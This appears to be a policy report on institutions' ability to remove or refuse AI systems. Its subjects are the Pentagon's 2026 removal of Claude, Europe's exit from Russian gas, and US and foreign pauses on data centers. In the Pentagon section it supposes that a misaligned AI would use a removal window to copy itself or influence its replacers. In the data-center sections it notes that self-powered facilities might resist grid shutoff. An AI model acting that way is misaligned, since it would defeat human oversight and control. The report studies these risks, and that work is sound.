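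On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei in person and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. He had not yet decided whether he was threatening to ban Claude as a danger to national security or to force Anthropic to provide it because it was essential to national security.

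On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so. Hegseth then ordered the designation, which he signed on March 3, and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Before Trump's order, one official told Axios that cutting ties with Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Officials found one within hours of the order, when OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

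### Seven months of removal

Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven, with Claude still in it, was helping officers pick and rank targets in Iran in real time after the ban. CBS News reported that a Pentagon memo on removing Anthropic's products covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare.

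Claude did not control any weapons, though that list makes it sound as if it did. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, describes it in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as something like a chatbot sitting on top of other software. It summarized information and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

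A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another is simple. Replacing what people have built around the old model takes longer. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software. Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the military contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times.

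According to the same report, some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others complied, and some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. One official thought the change was wasteful but said "no one wants to end their career over this".

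Kahn also expected mistakes during the changeover. People who have used Claude for months know where it tends to go wrong, and they will keep checking for those errors while the new model makes different ones.

The deadline also slipped by 33 days, though reliance may not be the reason. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. A March memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, moved the date to September 2, and an April memo moved it to September 29, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Davies signed the April memo a week after a federal judge in California had temporarily blocked the designation, and it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It looks as if lawyers restarted the six-month period to put it on safer legal ground.

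Civilian agencies moved much faster. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose own chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, refused a request to use Claude the day after the order. Trump had given these agencies no grace period, so their speed doesn't show that they needed Claude less. Three days after the order to stop using Claude, health department officials were telling staff to find out what depended on it.

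In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). On September 10 Emil Michael, the official who had led the talks with Anthropic, said about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

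Both men had reason to make the switch sound easy, since Michael had pushed for it and Palantir sells the software. Nobody has published an independent account of how difficult it was, but the dates are harder to misrepresent. If the Pentagon met its September deadline, the removal took seven months, well under the 12 to 18 months Saunders had given for certifying a single replacement. Either certification is quicker than he thought or someone shortened the process in this case.

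Contractors that used several suppliers of language models had less to change. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier. Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

### Two courts, two answers

The judges disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge under a different law, upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed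 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to do so. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

A win for Anthropic might not bring Claude back. Even the California judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She struck down only the punishment that came with that choice, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

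The majority in Washington worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail". The more the military needed Claude, the more damage it would suffer if Claude refused a task mid-operation. Reliance therefore became a reason to get rid of Claude, which reverses the usual argument about reliance. In the condition p × e × H > C, reliance had raised both H and C.

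In the California case, the government's technical argument was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic showed, and the government in the end did not dispute, that it had no way to reach a model once the military had installed it. That is reassuring for the military, but it weakens the hope that developers will switch off a dangerous AI. If Claude had started to misbehave on those networks, the Pentagon and the companies hosting the model would have had to stop it, because Anthropic could not.

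### How far the case carries over to physical leverage

This case counts against the worry that institutions won't remove an AI they depend on. During a war, an institution's leaders ordered out an AI system that their own staff thought was the best available, and the staff removed it. Reliance hardly slowed the decision, which took three days from ultimatum to order, but it did slow the people carrying out the order. One likely reason for the difference is that the staff would have to go back to Excel, while Trump and Hegseth would not.

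But removing software is a much smaller act than cutting the power. Nobody shut off electricity or withheld chips, and Claude kept working for Anthropic's other customers. More than a million people a day signed up for it in the week after the order.

The motive was also different. Hegseth used his power as a customer to push for fewer limits on what the military could do with AI. He was not responding to an AI that had attacked hospitals or deceived its operators. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology after the order. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos, the company's newer model, and White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. It is hard to imagine officials treating an AI they feared that way.

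Nothing suggests that Claude resisted its removal. The people who delayed it did so because they liked the tool, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move, though it fought the designation in court. Trump announced the removal on social media seven months before it was complete. A misaligned AI that learned of such an announcement would have had those seven months to copy itself or to influence the people replacing it.

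The Pentagon remained at least as dependent on AI as before. In September, one official told Vincent that staff could not bring a product to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

### Russian gas after 2022

Russian gas is an example of something that was more expensive for an institution to replace. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the gas that European Union countries imported. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, those countries could have hurt it badly by refusing to buy its gas, but at first they chose not to. On March 7 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said Europe had deliberately left energy out of its sanctions because it had no other way to secure its heating, transport, electricity and industry. European countries saw and believed the danger, which was on the news every night, but they held back because refusing the gas would have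 hurt them too.

Estimates of that cost varied widely. Economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann calculated that immediately stopping Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of its output. The head of BASF, a chemicals company that uses a lot of gas, warned that a sudden stop could cause the country's worst crisis since the Second World War.

Russia then made much of the decision for Europe. It cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April, and by early September it had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany. The German economy still grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. The gas stopped in stages, leaving a summer to fill the storage tanks, so the shock was milder than the one the economists had modeled. Even so, their forecast was much closer to the outcome than BASF's.

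Getting through it was very expensive. The benchmark gas price passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, after staying mostly around €20 for a decade. EU governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and companies from high energy prices, according to the think tank Bruegel. Prices had begun to climb before the invasion, however.

Europe replaced most of the Russian gas with gas from other suppliers. Norway became its largest supplier, and American companies more than doubled their shipments of liquefied gas by sea. From August 2022 to March 2024, Europeans also used about 18% less gas than their recent average, partly because winters were mild and prices were high.

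Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 15% in 2023, rose to 19% in 2024 as buyers took more of its liquefied gas, and fell to about 13% in 2025. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law banning Russian liquefied gas from the start of 2027 and pipeline gas from autumn 2027, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against. If the EU keeps to that timetable, it will have taken more than five years to end the imports.

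At the start of April 2022, about five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Lithuania announced that it had stopped importing Russian gas, the first EU country to do so. It had leased a floating terminal for liquefied gas, named *Independence*, in 2014 because it did not want Russia to be its only supplier. Germany had no such terminal when the war began and opened its first that December. The two governments had the same evidence about Russia and similar legal powers, but Lithuania could act on that evidence sooner because it had already paid for a fallback.

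### What the two removals have in common

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Russian gas in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance beforehand | The only large language model publicly known to be on classified networks | About 45% of gas imports |
| Time taken | About seven months | About two years to fall to 15%; full ban due in 2027 |
| Substitutes | Models from OpenAI and xAI | Norwegian and liquefied gas, lower consumption |
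| Known cost | Rebuilt software and slower work; no published total | More than €500 billion in government support |
| What the supplier did | Offered help with the move, sued over the designation | Cut off deliveries itself |

The Pentagon and Europe each gave up a supplier, but the Pentagon still uses AI and Europe still burns gas. Both also kept using the supplier they objected to until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon used a product in a war after labeling it a security risk, and European companies paid Russia for gas while their governments armed Ukraine.

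The people closest to the old supplier also seem to have overestimated how hard it would be to leave, which fits Saunders's estimate and BASF's warning. They may have been sincere, since those who know a system best see every difficulty in replacing it and have little reason to look for ways around them. Officials deciding whether to order a shutdown would get most of their cost estimates from people in the same position.

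Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, though, and they are not a fair sample. Both made the news because the supplier was removed. An agency that considered dropping an AI system, looked at the cost and quietly kept it would leave no public record.

### When there is nothing to switch to

If an order had covered every leading model at once, perhaps because they all shared a dangerous flaw, OpenAI could not have stepped in within hours, because the order would have covered its models too. For Europe, the equivalent would have been an order in the autumn of 2022 to stop using gas from any source. Even with record prices, consumption fell by less than a fifth, so heating would have failed in millions of homes.

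A substitute also changes how much danger an institution will tolerate while it prepares to leave. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 million a month to the institution using it, and removing it would have an 80% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm. (These figures are invented, like the utility's.) Each month of delay keeps the service going but adds another month of danger. Removing the AI at once is better if the monthly chance of harm × 0.8 × $10 billion is more than the value of the service lost that month. The institution pays the one-off cost of switching either way, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.

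| What is ready on the day the AI goes | Service lost per month | Monthly chance of harm that justifies removing it at once |
|---|---|---|
| A rival that works equally well | Nothing | Any |
| A rival that does 80% of the job | $20 million | More than 0.25% |
| No substitute | $100 million | More than 1.25% |

With nothing to switch to, the institution would accept five times as much danger as it would if a mediocre rival were available. The wait could also go on indefinitely, because no replacement is coming.

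In early 2026 the military could probably have managed without any language model. Claude mostly summarized material that analysts could still read themselves, though more slowly. Managing without AI will be harder once AI agents carry out whole tasks that nobody has done by hand for years.

The Pentagon's rules for removing Claude would have worked badly under an order covering every leading model. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a March memo that let Davies exempt a unit from the deadline if its work was critical to national security and "no viable alternative exists". With OpenAI and xAI available, few units could honestly claim that. If the order had banned their models too, every critical unit could have claimed it, and the exemptions would have kept AI running where a failure would do the most damage.

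## When have governments and voters refused AI land and power?

From January 1 to November 4, 2026, American voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and chose tighter control in 46, according to Ballotpedia figures in Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Two states and more than a hundred local governments also paused, banned or restricted data centers. People have been willing to use physical leverage against the AI industry, but almost all of these decisions concern data centers that haven't been built yet.

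### The pauses in New York and Texas

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. Her order covers any data center that could use 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental agency must withhold permits it has discretion to refuse, such as those for wetlands, air and water, until another department has studied the industry's effects on the grid, the environment and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

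The order is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that a project needing only local permits may be able to go ahead. The more than 130 data centers already in the state can keep running. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the order also exempts facilities used mainly for research, including Empire AI, a consortium that runs computers for AI research at New York's universities. Hochul said she was concerned that ordinary customers would pay for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the grid.

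New York gave up relatively little, because the largest data centers had mostly gone elsewhere (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Texas had more to lose, since it had courted the industry. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data center waiting to join the Texas grid before approving any more. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts of new power requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The audit covers tax breaks, water, cooling, on-site power, ownership and effects on the community, and it does not apply to data centers already operating (Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*).

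The pressure in Texas soon eased. In September the state's utility commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). By November 18, environmental regulators were reviewing data-center permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The grid operator, ERCOT, had said it would finish its audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

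### Towns, counties and ballots

More than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Most of these measures were pauses to give officials time to write rules (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). The examples below come from Greenwood and from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

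| Place | Length of pause | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days | Electricity, water, noise and air quality |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 6 months | Developers had approached neighboring towns |
| Superior, Wisconsin | 1 year | Google had proposed a data center in a neighboring city |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | Time to write land-use and environmental rules |
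| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 | Limited water supply |

Some of these places had no pending proposals. Boise's council approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, when the city had no applications to build one.

Loudoun County, Virginia, is a more surprising case because data centers provide a large share of its tax revenue. It is at the center of the Northern Virginia cluster that Dominion supplies. In September its board voted to pause new data center applications, DCD reported. The vote suggests that income from data centers doesn't always stop local officials from restricting them. But the county keeps the taxes from its existing data centers, so it could afford to turn down more.

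Voters decided 41 of the 47 data center ballot measures on November 3. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Of the 40 results against data centers, 20 imposed a ban or a pause, including 12 partial bans. Another nine were nonbinding.

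People tend to organize a vote where a data center is already controversial, so these communities are not a random sample. But national polls also show opposition. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of more than 3,200 adults, 65% opposed having a data center in their area.

### What people object to

Opponents of nearby data centers mostly cite local harm. In a Gallup survey, half of them mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy (Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026)). According to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, another 22% cited quality of life, such as traffic and property values, and about 20% cited utility bills and the cost of living.

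People mentioned AI itself more often when a pollster asked about it. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) let 1,000 people choose several considerations from a list. The top two were higher energy or water prices (58.8%) and environmental damage (50.4%), but 43.7% chose job losses from AI or automation, and 36.5% chose AI changing society for the worse. Fear of AI is common, but it may be a supporting reason more often than the main one. Neither poll's reported answers include the danger that AI might escape human control.

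The measures mostly concern physical impact. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, half a million gallons of water a day, or 20 megawatts of power. This rule could apply to a warehouse but might not apply to a small data center running a dangerous AI. Voters in Conneaut and Defiance, also in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

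A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March is more openly about AI. It would halt construction and upgrades of data centers nationwide until Congress passes an AI law. That law would have to require the government to review AI products for safety before release and include policies to prevent job losses, according to S&P Global (2026), which suspected the bill was partly theatrics.

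These motives affect how long the opposition will last. A developer can satisfy people who object to water use by installing a different cooling system, and people who object to higher bills by paying for grid upgrades, without making the AI any safer.

### Refusing a new building and stopping a running one

American zoning law generally lets an existing building keep its lawful use when the rules change. Developers who have spent heavily on a project may also have a legal right to finish it, a question Davis Wright Tremaine raises about New York's order. So a town that can refuse a proposed data center with a single vote may have to go to court or pay compensation to close an existing one.

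A town also gives up much less by refusing a data center. It loses taxes and some jobs, but its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere, so people who use a chatbot every day can vote against the building without expecting to lose the chatbot.

The condition p × e × H > C shows why local harm is such an effective argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center would pay a town $20 million a year in taxes but has a 90% chance of costing residents $30 million a year in noise, lost water and higher bills. If a refusal is certain to prevent that harm, it prevents $27 million of expected harm a year, which is more than the lost taxes, so the town should refuse.

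If the developer can put the same computers in the next county, a refusal prevents almost none of the danger from AI, so e is close to zero. Residents who worry only about that danger would then not find refusing worth $20 million a year, however frightened they are. A national government could prevent much more of the danger, but switching off running systems would disrupt users such as hospitals and banks. The ballot results are weak evidence of whether a government would accept that disruption.

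Still, the results are evidence against the broader worry that the AI industry's money and usefulness will leave nobody willing to oppose it. Hundreds of thousands of people refused, many for different reasons, without needing to agree on how dangerous AI is.

Texas has gone further than most places in restricting power to data centers that are already connected to the grid. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to curtail their grid use, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside the federal commission's jurisdiction, so the state avoids the dispute that blocked most of PJM's curtailment plan. But the law is meant for power shortages, and a data center with backup generators could keep its AI running through one.

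### How much was blocked, and where it went

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, it blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). If no project appears in both counts, the total for the half-year is at least 120 projects worth about $198 billion.

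These figures are hard to convert into a share of planned capacity. *843个反对团体遍布49州，数据中心在美国建不动了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the 45 projects equal more than half the number of large new developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. But developers may have announced many of the blocked projects in earlier quarters, and the totals combine short delays with cancellations. Data Center Watch also tracks political opposition, so it is more likely to notice controversial projects.

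Data center projects with a total capacity of 16 gigawatts were due in 2026, and in February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). That would be about 5 to 8 gigawatts if the late projects were of average size. Sightline also blamed shortages of power and equipment, so local opposition could account for only part of the delays.

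The other estimate is for Texas, where the research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). This is about 12% of the data-center capacity waiting to join the Texas grid. Many requests never lead to a building, so the share of serious projects at risk of delay was probably higher. But this was a forecast of delay, and nobody had permanently refused those projects.

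Spending on AI kept growing despite these refusals. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend up to 80% more on capital projects in 2026 than in 2025. Uko (2026) also reported in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that investment in data centers was still rising.

It is unclear how many of the blocked projects moved. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so a hundred refusals cover about 0.3% of them. But far fewer than 39,000 have the power lines, land and fiber-optic cables a large data center needs. Harpersville and Superior both acted after developers showed interest in neighboring communities, which suggests that officials there expected projects to spread or move.

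In a May poll by the Rainey Center, 48% of respondents wanted the country to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% wanted to make it easier to build them at home. If data centers moved overseas, American utilities and courts would lose their physical leverage over them.

### The pushback

State legislatures have been less willing to act than towns. Lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions, according to a count cited by the North Dakota Legislature (2026), but most failed. Bills in Oklahoma and South Dakota did not advance (McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*). Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April (Uptime Institute's *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations*, 2026). Maine voters still approved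 three local six-month pauses in November.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than Governor Hochul's order, with a 20-megawatt threshold, but she had not signed it by August. As of early September, only New York and Texas had statewide blocks on permits (Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026)). In both states the governor imposed the block alone, which is a quick way to act but lets the next governor undo it just as quickly.

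States can also overrule their towns. When San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, a state senator promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that legislatures are unlikely to override local limits on data centers, as some have for housing, because data centers are too unpopular.

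President Trump wants data centers built in America and has said that communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor". In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and make federal land available for them, where local zoning has much less force. Congress could go further, as it did for mobile phones in 1996. It barred towns from prohibiting wireless service outright and from rejecting antennas because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers could leave towns some say over noise and land but take away their power to refuse.

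Developers can also avoid a pause on grid connections by generating their own power. But they still need land and permits, and gas turbines add noise and air pollution, which may turn more neighbors against the project.

### Limits in other countries

Several countries restricted data centers before chatbots were widely used. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, then resumed approvals in 2022 with small allocations of capacity for efficient designs. The Netherlands paused permits for the largest data centers in 2022 and later confined them to two northern municipalities. Local campaigns against data centers have since spread in Europe, Australia and South Africa, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网).

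Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in about 2021, but sites that already had contracts kept growing. Data centers' share of the country's electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

In December 2025 the Irish regulator allowed new data centers to connect to the grid if they provide enough generation or storage of their own to match their demand. This protects other customers in a shortage, but it also means that cutting the grid supply might not stop one of these data centers in an emergency.
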